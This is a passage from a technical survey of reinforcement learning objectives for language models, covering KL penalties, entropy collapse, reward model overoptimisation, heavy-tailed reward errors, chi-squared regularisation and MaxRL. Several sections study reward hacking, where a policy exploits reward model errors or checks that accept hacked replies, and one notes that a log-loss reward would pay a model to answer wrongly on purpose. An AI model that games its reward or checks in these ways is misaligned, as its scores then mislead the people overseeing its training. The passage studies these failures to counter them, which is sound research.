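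The theorem generalises this. Suppose that entropy, as a function of the parameters, is concave along the straight line from the current parameters to every set of parameters that the next update could produce. Then the expected entropy after the update is at most the entropy before it. This is Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a concave function is no higher than the function at the average. If the curvature along those lines is at most −μ, the step size is η and each update uses m replies, then

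E[H after] ≤ H before − μ η² F / (2m)

where F is the average squared length of ∇ ln π_θ. With F and μ above zero, the fall is strict.

The theorem applies only where entropy is concave. With two replies, entropy is a concave function of the score gap only while both probabilities lie between about 18 and 82 percent. Outside that range, a small step slightly raises the expected entropy. The theorem can therefore explain how a model starts to lose variety, but it does not by itself cover the late stages of a collapse. Whether large networks satisfy the concavity condition is an open empirical question.

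The theory gets some support from an odd prediction about training in which every reply earns −1 instead of 1. Each step then makes the reply the model just wrote less likely. Common replies come up most, so entropy should usually rise. But the average gradient is still zero, and the theorem still applies. In the example with two replies, entropy rises to 0.657 with probability 0.7 and falls to 0.464 with probability 0.3, for an average of 0.599. Entropy should therefore show frequent small rises and rare large drops. Huang and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on school mathematics problems, though they used only one random seed for each setting.

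Real reinforcement learning also has noisy updates and a policy that generates its own training data. Huang and colleagues compared ways of computing the advantage and found that those that reduce the noise slowed the loss of entropy. The runs eventually reached similar rewards on the training set.

### What would tell the explanations apart

The four causes can operate together, but they respond to different interventions.

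| Cause | What should reduce the loss | What should make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated target | A higher β or corrected rewards | Random seed, step size |
| Misspecification | A more flexible network | Smaller steps |
| Taste for typical text | Labels corrected for typicality | Anything, where the reward is an automatic check |
| Sampling noise | Smaller steps, more replies per update | Relabelling the data |

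(The second column assumes that training is long enough to converge.)

The noise explanation makes the most precise prediction. The entropy lost per step is proportional to η²/m, and the number of steps needed to cover the same distance is proportional to 1/η. Halving the step size and training for twice as long should therefore roughly halve the entropy lost to noise and leave the part that comes from the target unchanged. If runs that differ only in their seed collapse onto different replies, the target cannot be the reason, because it is the same for all of them.

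Diversity also collapses under RLVR, where no annotator judges the replies, so annotators' taste is not the only cause. Their taste may still contribute indirectly, because many models go through preference training before RLVR.

Another test is to plot the log-probability of each correct reply to a prompt under the trained model against its log-probability under the reference model. At the RLVR target, the points lie on a line with slope one. A preference for typical text gives a slope of γ if the replies are equally good in other respects. Noise scatters the points differently for each seed. A slope above one can also arise because plain policy gradients without a penalty favour replies that were already common, so the test is most reliable when the penalty is strong enough to hold the policy near its target.

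## What the penalty guarantees when the reward is wrong

Errors in the reward affect the target distribution just as correct judgements do. If the reward model scores a reply too high by e, the error multiplies that reply's odds under the target by exp(e/β). Suppose D's score of 2 on the toy prompt is a mistake, and D should score 0, the same as A.

| β | KL from reference | Average measured reward | Average true reward |
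|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.85 | 0.14 |
| Near zero | 3.00 | 2 | 0 |

At β = 1 the true reward has risen, because much of A's probability has moved to B and C, which have higher true reward. As β falls further, D gets most of the probability and the policy becomes worse than the reference model. Researchers call this decline overoptimisation or reward hacking. A KL penalty protects against it only to the extent that the reward model's errors are small near the reference model and grow with distance from it.

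### The rise and fall of true reward

Asking people to judge a policy at every stage of training is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised against the proxies. As the KL divergence from the starting model grew, the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL, and a and b for fitted constants, the gold score followed

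best-of-n: R = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b ln d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero where the KL is e² ≈ 7.4 times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the scores up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

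Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their peaks were higher and came later. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so knowing a safe KL for one method is little help in choosing one for the other.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its strength, the gold score at any given KL stayed the same. The penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller KL, as stopping early would. It did raise the proxy score at a given KL. The theory predicts this, because the target has the highest measured reward of any policy at the same KL, but it does not guarantee anything about true reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and PPO already limits how far each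 update can move the policy.

Collecting new comparisons during training should help more. If the constants stay the same and each of k rounds covers an equal share of d, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of b d ln k. The experiment did not test this prediction.

### Later tests of the curves

The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality for methods such as DPO by win rates judged by GPT-4, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted them well. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so these data give little support for the logarithm in the formula.

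*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) repeated the test of the penalty with newer models. A judge trained from Qwen3-14B provided the reward for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, and the much larger gpt-oss-120b served as the gold standard. Reward hacking was similar at penalty strengths of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

Two other papers from 2026 propose protections against reward hacking other than the divergence penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* penalises the size of the gradient to steer training towards flat regions, where the reward model tends to be more accurate. This method did better than a KL penalty in RLHF and prevented the policy from exploiting an AI judge of mathematics answers. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*,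 Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward model's score kept rising, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. To counter this, they had a language model read the policy's replies during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. These penalties allowed longer training and gave better final results.

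How far a policy can safely move should also depend on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for replies whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation s:

gain in true reward ≤ s √( 2 min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. The part with K applies even when the reward is perfect. The other part arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which roughly 2pM suit the prompt, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of those. Even with p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises this limit only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

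The test of the dependence on M used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. A curve in √(ln M) accounted for 95 to 99 percent of the variation in peak true reward. A curve in ln M fitted almost as well, while curves in M or √M fitted much worse. The experiment reweighted or selected samples from a fixed model and trained no policy, so it is stronger evidence for the limit set by the data than for any rule for training.

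The proof that a policy can come close to the limit uses a proxy that is the best possible estimate of true reward given the comparisons. With this proxy, increasing the KL divergence beyond what the data support neither raises nor lowers true reward. The falls that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from proxies worse than this ideal.

### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a reply and X is the error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0, the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than exp(−tx) as x grows. Financial returns are a standard example, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

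If the measured reward U of the reference model's replies is heavy-tailed, then for any reward level and any positive number, some policy has an average measured reward above that level and a KL below that number. One such policy raises the probability of scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, where c is the desired gain in average reward, and leaves relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. The average measured reward then rises by at least about c. The KL is about (c/t) ln( (c/t) / P(U > t) ), where P(U > t) is the probability under the reference model. This goes to zero as t grows, because in a heavy tail −ln P(U > t) can stay small compared with t.

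For example, suppose a group of outputs has a total probability of 10^−12 under the reference model and each has a measured reward of a million, while ordinary replies score about zero. Moving 0.001 of the probability onto these outputs adds 1,000 to the average measured reward. The KL is 0.001 × ln(10^9) − 0.001, or about 0.02 nats, so β would have to be above 50,000 for the penalty to outweigh the gain. If the outputs are actually no better than ordinary replies, the policy is no better than the reference model, and about 999 in every 1,000 replies are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" for this kind of outcome, in which optimisation produces an enormous measured reward but no real improvement.

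The same problem affects the normaliser Z, which is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's replies. For a heavy-tailed reward, this average is infinite at every β, so the objective has no maximum and the target distribution does not exist. Real models produce replies of limited length, so Z is finite, but a few scores that are extreme enough have much the same effect.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Policy gradient training would need about 10^12 samples to produce the outputs in the example, unless similar but more common outputs also scored highly and led the policy towards them.

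### Light-tailed errors, and what the measurements show

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the average true utility under the target grows without limit as β goes to zero.

For example, suppose the true utility V and the reward's error X are independent and normally distributed, with variances 1 and 3. The target for penalty strength β raises the average of V by 1/β and the average of X by 3/β, at a KL of 2/β². At β = 1, the measured reward rises by 4 and the true utility by 1, whereas a perfect reward would have raised utility by 2 for the same KL of 2 nats. Three quarters of the measured gain is error, but the true utility still rises at every β.

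Independent, light-tailed noise therefore cannot explain curves that rise and then fall. Either some errors are heavy-tailed, or the errors depend on the quality of the reply. Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the more likely cause, and they show that it can cause harm even when the errors average zero at every level of quality. Suppose the utility V follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the error has standard deviation 2 when V is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from mediocre replies with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores never raises the average utility above 1.

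To see which kind of tail real reward models have, they scored random token sequences with Starling 7B and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They also scored 16,000 chatbot replies with Starling. The scores looked light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random sequences, which were ambiguous. They then searched for inputs that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would add 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.02. This is the opposite of the heavy-tailed example. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, the two models date from 2024 or earlier, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

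Limiting the reward to a fixed range removes heavy tails, so right-or-wrong rewards cannot cause this failure, but they can still be wrong. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies checks that accept some hacked replies along with correct ones. Among the replies such a check accepts, a strong KL penalty keeps the ratio of hacked to correct the same as in the reference model. In one small experiment, training had reduced the share of hacks below the reference model's. Raising β to 0.3 undid this and cut accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent. The penalty helps only when the reference model's mix is better than the one training would reach without it.

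### A penalty on the ratio instead of its logarithm

In the heavy-tailed example, the policy makes some outputs a billion times more probable, but the logarithm in the KL penalty turns this ratio into 21. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which uses the ratio itself:

χ²(π || π_ref) = ½ ( C − 1 ), where C is the average of π/π_ref over the policy's replies

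In the example, C is 0.001 × 10^9 plus about 1 for the ordinary replies, or roughly a million. The chi-squared penalty at β = 1 is therefore about 500,000, far more than the 1,000 gained in measured reward. The optimum under this penalty gives the overrated outputs a probability of about one in a million, while the KL target at β = 1 gives them nearly all the probability.

C is the right quantity to control because it limits how much a reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. Let e(y) be the error on a reply and ε the root-mean-square error over the reference model's replies. The policy's average error is the reference model's average of (π/π_ref) × e. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

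average of |e| under the policy ≤ ε √C

The example reaches this limit. An error of a million on outputs with probability 10^−12 gives ε = 1, which looks harmless in any test on ordinary replies. √C is 1,000, which exactly equals the false gain. No similar bound holds for KL, which was only 0.02 in the example.

Huang and colleagues apply the idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO) in a method called χPO, which replaces ln(π/π_ref) in the DPO loss with π/π_ref + ln(π/π_ref) and clips extreme values. They retain the logarithm because it keeps every probability above zero, which the derivation requires. If rewards range from 0 to R, no reply at the new optimum is more than about 1 + R/β times as probable as under π_ref. With the KL penalty alone, the limit is exp(R/β) times. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, these limits are 21 and about 500 million.

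For example, suppose the reference model produces a decent reply, worth 0.5, with probability 0.5, and a worthless reply with probability 0.49. It also produces two rare replies with probability 0.005 each, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. There is a 13 percent chance that neither rare reply appears in 100 comparisons, and in that case the data can't show which of the two is better. Suppose the reward model then scores the worthless one higher.

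| Policy | Decent reply | Overrated rare reply | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.26 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Chi-squared and KL penalties, β = 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.47 |

Increasing β to about 0.22 raises the KL policy's true reward to 0.42, its maximum. Huang and colleagues show that as the dataset grows, the gap to the decent reply closes exponentially more slowly under KL, even with the best β for each dataset size.

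Their main theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy π*. With n comparisons of replies from the reference model, and a suitable β, the shortfall in true reward is at most of the order of

V e^(2R) √( C* ln(|Π|/δ) / n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. C* is the value of C for π*, |Π| is the number of policies the network can express, and V bounds the differences in implicit reward. The trained policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy whose replies the data cover well, however badly they cover the rest. For plain DPO, the bound depends on the worst-covered policy instead.

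The theorem assumes that preferences follow Bradley–Terry and that the network can represent the optimum. The factor e^(2R) is large, about 22,000 for R = 5, so the formula shows how the error scales but gives no usable number for a real model. If annotators consistently misjudge common replies, ε stays large no matter how much data developers collect, and no penalty on distance removes that error.

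Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summaries of Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table gives win rates against a baseline, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

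At the usual DPO setting, in the first row, the difference is within the margin of error. In the other rows, bad settings harm χPO much less than DPO, but the same β restrains χPO more strongly, so part of the difference comes from a heavier penalty. χPO still lost eight points with four passes at β = 0.05, so it reduces overoptimisation but does not eliminate it.

### Rare bad outputs when the reward is right

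Even a correct reward does not remove every bad output. Suppose the reference model writes a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model correctly scores it 5 points below every other reply. At β = 1, the target distribution multiplies the harmful reply's odds by e^−5, reducing its probability to about 7 in 10 million. A service that answered a billion such prompts would produce the harmful reply about 670 times. Eliminating it would raise the average reward by only 0.000003.

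With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the target distribution gives the harmful reply a probability of about 10^−26. The obstacle to reaching that target is sampling. Once the model's probability of giving that reply has fallen to one in a million, a run that samples 1,000 replies per update will draw it only about once in 1,000 updates.

Zhao and colleagues' method, which they call RePULSe, finds such replies with a second model trained to write them. That model's target is proportional to π_θ(y) exp(−k r(y)), where k sets the emphasis on low rewards. Each update of the policy combines two parts:

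policy gradient of the reward − α × (average of ∇ ln π_θ over the bad replies)

For the second part, Zhao and colleagues first tried an ordinary policy gradient on the bad replies, with the average reward of those replies as the baseline. This failed because it reinforced the bad replies that scored above the average, so the policy learned to write replies that were bad but not the worst.

Besides the two-token test, they trained two small chat models on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. The 135-million-parameter SmolLM wrote up to 20 tokens per reply, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote up to 100. A reply counted as bad if it scored below −5 for SmolLM, whose scores ran from about −7 to 7, or below −7 for Llama, whose scores ran from about −10 to 10. All methods had the same limit on samples, so RePULSe made half as many policy updates. It still achieved a better trade-off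 between average reward after the KL penalty and the share of bad replies, although for SmolLM the advantage appeared only where bad replies were already rare.

RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack, though the test used only ten prompts. For each prompt, the researchers searched for a ten-token suffix that would provoke a bad reply, then drew 1,000 replies. RePULSe lowered the share of prompts that produced at least one bad reply.

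The tests are too small to measure the very low probabilities that motivate the method. Each trained Llama model generated 10,000 test replies, which is too few to detect a failure rate of one in a million. The penalties were also strong, at β = 0.2 and β = 2, so that training could come close to convergence. With weaker penalties, RePULSe did much worse than ordinary reinforcement learning that made twice as many updates, although Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to do better than it with enough computation.

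The method also requires developers to train a model to produce harmful text, which would be dangerous if a capable version leaked. Because the search targets low scores, it misses any harmful reply that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

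## Objectives with a different divergence or target

Maximising reward minus a KL penalty amounts to choosing a target distribution and minimising the reverse KL from the policy to it. Developers can also keep the target and measure distance from it differently, aim at another distribution, or change the reward. (The chi-squared penalty is one such change, since a new penalty gives a new optimum.)

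### Forward KL to the filtered model

When replies are simply right or wrong, an attractive target is the filtered model p*, the reference model conditioned on a correct reply. Dymetman rules out reverse KL to p*, which is infinite for any softmax model, but forward KL is finite. Its gradient is

∇KL(p* || π_θ) = −Σ p*(y) ∇ ln π_θ(y)

This is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on replies drawn from p*. The simplest way to get such replies is to sample from the reference model and keep the correct ones. If the reference model is right once in a thousand attempts, each training example takes about a thousand samples.

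In 2021 Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues used the policy's own replies instead, which are correct more and more often as training proceeds. Importance weights make up for the difference between the policy and the target:

∇KL(p* || π_θ) = −E_π[ ( p*(y)/π_θ(y) − 1 ) ∇ ln π_θ(y) ]

The −1 is a baseline. For a correct reply, p*(y) is π_ref(y)/c, where c is the reference model's success rate on the prompt. The program can estimate c from the same samples by averaging π_ref(y)/π_θ(y), with wrong replies counted as zero. All the samples come from the policy, but the reference model has to stay in memory to score them.

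Dongyoung Go and colleagues extended the method in 2023 to every f-divergence. An f-divergence is the average of f(π_θ/p*) under p*, where f is convex and f(1) = 0. The gradient is again a policy gradient, with −f′(π_θ/p*) in place of the reward.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use a family of f-divergences with one parameter, α. It runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL as α approaches 1, and the quantity that replaces the reward is

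( (p*(y)/π_θ(y))^(1−α) − 1 ) / (1 − α)

Suppose A, B and C are correct replies to the toy prompt, D is wrong, and the policy has drifted towards A.

| Reply | Filtered model | Policy | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.53 | 0.90 | −0.42 | −0.47 | −0.54 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.05 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| C | 0.16 | 0.03 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| D | 0 | 0.02 | −1 | −2 | −1,000 |

A gets a negative value here, even though it is correct, because the policy writes it too often. A right-or-wrong reward would treat A, B and C alike. The penalty for a wrong reply is 1/(1 − α), so when α is near 1, the penalty is much larger than the differences among correct replies, and the update is almost the same as with plain reward.

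At small α, a correct reply that the policy rarely generates can get a very large weight. Kruszewski and colleagues therefore drop the constant 1/(1 − α) and cap the rest of the weight at 10. Without the cap, training was unstable when α was about 0.5 or lower.

They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that writes proofs for the Lean proof checker. They used 10,000 theorems and held out 200 of them for testing. GRPO without a penalty had much higher pass@1 than the starting model, but the starting model scored higher at pass@16. On one theorem, the GRPO model wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts. Training with α = 0.25 gave the highest pass@256 of all the methods and still improved pass@1 considerably. With α at 0.995 or more, pass@1 matched that of the reinforcement learning methods, and coverage was usually better.

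No setting was best at every number of attempts. Plain GRPO and α = 0.999 made many theorems easy to solve, but the resulting models failed in 256 attempts to solve others that the starting model could solve. The model trained with α = 0.25 lost only three theorems this way. An ordinary KL penalty with β = 0.1 gave the same count, so part of the benefit does not require a new divergence.

If the network could represent the filtered model and training converged, every α would lead to the same policy. The differences between the runs are therefore evidence against GX-Chen and colleagues' view that the divergence matters little for large models, at least at this scale and after 200 training steps. The runs don't show whether the network or the optimiser causes these differences. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest raising α gradually during training. If the final model keeps more variety than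 one trained at high α throughout, the path of training affects the result. The evidence so far comes from one task and one starting model.

### A penalty only among correct replies

The ordinary KL penalty also charges the policy for becoming more accurate. If c is the policy's success rate, c_ref the reference model's, and + and − mark a model conditioned on right and wrong replies, then

KL(π || π_ref) = KL(c || c_ref) + c KL(π⁺ || π_ref⁺) + (1 − c) KL(π⁻ || π_ref⁻)

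where KL(c || c_ref) compares just the two success rates. If the reference model is right 10 percent of the time, the filtered model has a KL of 2.30 nats from it. All of that comes from the first term, since the filtered model keeps the correct replies in proportion.

Huang and colleagues penalise only KL(π⁺ || π_ref⁺), which they call conditional KL. With this penalty, the filtered model maximises the objective at every β above zero, because it has perfect accuracy and incurs no penalty. The accuracy of the ideal policy therefore no longer depends on β.

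The estimate needs only the policy's replies and their probabilities under both models. For each correct reply in a group, the program computes ln(π_θ/π_ref), subtracts the average over the group's correct replies, and then subtracts β times the result from the reward. Wrong replies are not adjusted. Suppose the drifted policy above writes A three times and B once. The log ratios are 0.59 for A and −1.79 for B, and their average over the four replies is almost zero, so each A loses 0.59β of reward and B gains 1.79β.

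The penalty is zero for a group with fewer than two correct replies, so the method has the least effect on the hardest prompts. Huang and colleagues drew four replies per prompt. At a success rate of 10 percent, only 5 percent of groups of that size contain at least two correct replies.

In runs with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the MATH dataset, conditional KL at β = 1 preserved variety among correct replies about as well as the ordinary penalty at β = 0.3, and its accuracy was consistently higher. It also gave better pass@k than the ordinary penalty on competition problems much harder than the training set, where the run without a penalty had collapsed. Each setting had one random seed, so small differences between the curves mean little.

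### Maximising the log of the success rate

In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) introduce MaxRL, which changes the objective for right-or-wrong rewards from the success rate c to ln c. If one treats "the reply is correct" as the observed data, ln c is its log-likelihood, so MaxRL applies maximum likelihood, the pretraining principle, to correctness.

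Huang and colleagues show that it is also a forward KL. On correct replies, π⁺(y) = π_θ(y)/c, so

KL(π⁺ || π_θ) = Σ π⁺(y) ln(1/c) = −ln c

Maximising ln c thus minimises the forward KL from the policy's own correct replies to the policy. The gradient is

∇ ln c = (1/c) ∇c = E_π⁺[ ∇ ln π_θ(y) ]

which is one step of supervised fine-tuning on the policy's current correct replies. Plain reward maximisation also amounts to fine-tuning on those replies, but it counts a prompt in proportion to how many correct replies the prompt produces. With ln c, every prompt counts equally.

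For two prompts with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, expected reward gives ∇c the same weight, 1. The logarithm gives weights of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 and 1/0.1 = 10, so it weights ∇c nine times as heavily for the harder prompt as for the easier one. The table adds two more success rates and the weights for GRPO and for MaxRL with 16 replies per prompt.

| Success rate | Expected reward | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 replies | ln c |
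|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |

GRPO gives a nearly solved prompt, with a success rate of 0.9, the same weight as a nearly hopeless one, with a success rate of 0.1. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that this contributes to the drop in pass@k when a dataset contains many easy problems.

A program cannot compute ln c exactly, and MaxRL simply averages ∇ ln π_θ over the correct replies among N samples. If there are none, it skips the prompt. Each correct reply is a draw from π⁺, and at least one turns up with probability 1 − (1 − c)^N, so the average update is

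(1 − (1 − c)^N) × ∇c / c = Σ_{k=1}^{N} (1/k) ∇pass@k

With N = 1 sample, the objective is ordinary reward maximisation, and as N grows its gradient approaches ∇ ln c. Using more samples therefore changes the objective as well as reducing noise. *RL2ML* (2026) builds a wider family of objectives that keeps this exact match between the number of samples and the objective.

To reduce variance, the usual implementation subtracts the group's mean reward and then divides by that mean, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If 1 reply in 16 is correct, that reply gets an advantage of 15 and each wrong reply gets −1.

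Tajwar and colleagues first checked the approximation on image classification, where exact maximum likelihood is possible. With enough samples, MaxRL closely tracked exact maximum likelihood, while plain policy gradients made hardly any progress from a low initial success rate. On a million generated mazes, a small transformer trained by MaxRL with 16 attempts per maze did better than one trained by GRPO with 128.

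They then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, with 16 replies per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO at one attempt. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the base model's. When a perfect checker picked out correct replies, GRPO needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL to get the same result.

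For any single prompt, MaxRL and plain reward have the same average gradient up to a factor, so MaxRL changes only how much weight each prompt gets relative to the others. It does nothing to keep the correct replies to a prompt in their original proportions, so its better coverage more likely comes from continued learning on hard problems. Consistent with this, GRPO drove the success rates of individual prompts towards 0 or 1, while under MaxRL they stayed spread out.

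Emphasizing rare successes becomes a weakness when the check makes mistakes. If the check accepts 1 percent of wrong replies, about one accepted reply in 900 is wrong on a prompt that the policy solves 90 percent of the time, but about half are wrong on a prompt it solves 1 percent of the time. Budianu and Bejar point out in *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown* that a single mislabelled success on a hard prompt gets the largest weight the method can give.

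MaxRL also requires right-or-wrong rewards. Huang and colleagues sketch an extension that rescales a bounded reward to between 0 and 1 and treats it as the probability of accepting the reply. The objective is then the log of the average rescaled reward. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and the thesis *The Tail and the Judge* also build on MaxRL. The thesis extends it to continuous rewards because training on the average reward neglects the rare excellent outcomes that a later selection step is meant to find.

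### Probability in proportion to reward

All these targets inherit the reference model's or the policy's preferences among correct replies. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a target that does not, in which each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. The method, inverse probability scaling, divides the reward of an outcome o by the policy's probability of reaching it, p(o), and treats p(o) as a constant when differentiating:

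E[ (r(o)/p(o)) ∇ ln p(o) ] = Σ r(o) ∇ ln p(o)

Following this gradient minimises the forward KL from the reward-proportional distribution to the policy, up to a constant factor. With the toy rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2, the optimum gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Adding 1 to every reward changes these probabilities to 0.125, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.375. The method therefore needs a reward with a meaningful zero, which human comparisons don't provide.

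The method also needs a sensible definition of an outcome. If every correct string of tokens were a separate outcome, the target would consist mostly of long, strange but correct replies. The practical version, IPS-GRPO, groups replies by their final result and estimates p(o) from the result's frequency in the group. If 12 of 16 replies reach one correct result and 4 reach another, the scaled rewards are 1.33 and 4 per reply, so both results get the same total reward. If all 16 results differ, every reward grows by the same factor, which GRPO's normalisation cancels. If the problem has only one correct answer, the scaling doesn't add variety to the reasoning that leads to it.

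Problems with several valid answers are natural tests of these objectives. In the HypoSpace benchmark, a model proposes hypotheses consistent with given observations, and all the valid hypotheses can be listed. The table gives the percentage of valid hypotheses that a fine-tuned language model found.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
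| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

The gains are large but depend on the settings. The 43.9 percent figure is the best result from fifteen combinations of group size and a lower limit on the estimated p(o). The other results ranged from 17.6 to 42.2 percent, and with four replies per group the method barely beat GRPO.

Zhu and colleagues introduced FlowRL in 2025, basing it on generative flow networks, a method for sampling objects in proportion to a reward. Its target is proportional to exp(r/β). When the policy matches this target, ln Z + ln π_θ(y) − r(y)/β is zero for every reply, so training can learn an estimate of ln Z and minimise the square of this expression. On the policy's own samples, the gradient points in the same direction as that of the reverse KL to the target, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* therefore classifies FlowRL as mode-seeking. If the target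 also includes the reference model's probability as a factor, it is the same as the RLHF target, and FlowRL differs only in how it trains the policy to reach it.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (May 2026) proposes DMPO, which compares distributions only within a group of sampled replies. The target gives each reply a share of the group proportional to exp(r/τ), where τ is a temperature. The policy's share is proportional to the exponential of the reply's average log-probability per token. DMPO adds the squared difference between the two shares to the GRPO loss, so it needs no samples beyond GRPO's own. The paper presents this as a stable substitute for forward KL, whose gradient can explode when the policy's share is tiny.

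On NP-Bench, a set of hard optimisation problems such as route planning, DMPO achieved a solution quality of 43.9 percent and GRPO achieved 40.1 percent. On a version with images, the figures were 43.1 and 38.4 percent. The paper also reports gains of 2.0 percent in mathematics and 2.3 percent on unrelated tasks.

The theoretical case is weaker than these results. When two distributions are close, forward and reverse KL have the same quadratic approximation, so a squared error doesn't favour either direction. Because of the averaging over tokens, if two 500-token replies differ in reward by 1 and τ = 1, an exact match requires a difference of one nat per token, which makes the better reply e^500 times as probable. Only replies with equal rewards end up roughly balanced. The benefit may come from this balancing, which ordinary GRPO doesn't do.

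### A reward for stated confidence

Changing the reward can address calibration as well. A right-or-wrong reward is the same whether the model presents an answer as certain or as a guess. Suppose the model also states a probability q that its answer is correct, and the reward is

v − (q − v)²

where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second part is squared error, a strictly proper scoring rule. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The best report is q = p, and with honest reports the answer most likely to be right still earns the most.

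In the earlier group of questions, A is right 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent. Answering A with 70 percent confidence earns 0.49 on average, answering A with 100 percent confidence earns 0.40, and answering B with an honest 30 percent earns 0.09.

Log loss would not work here, although it is also strictly proper. If the reward is v + ln(probability given to what happened), the expected reward for an honest report is p minus the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p, which is negative when p is below about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero gets a reward of 0, so the model would get more reward on hard questions by answering wrongly on purpose.

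Mehul Damani and colleagues trained reasoning models with the squared-error reward in 2025. They reported better calibration than with a right-or-wrong reward alone, both on tasks like those in training and on others, with no loss of accuracy. The improvement is in the confidence the model writes down. The optimal policy in the example still answers A every time, so how often it gives an answer remains a poor guide to whether that answer is right.

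### Whether the divergence or the reward does the work

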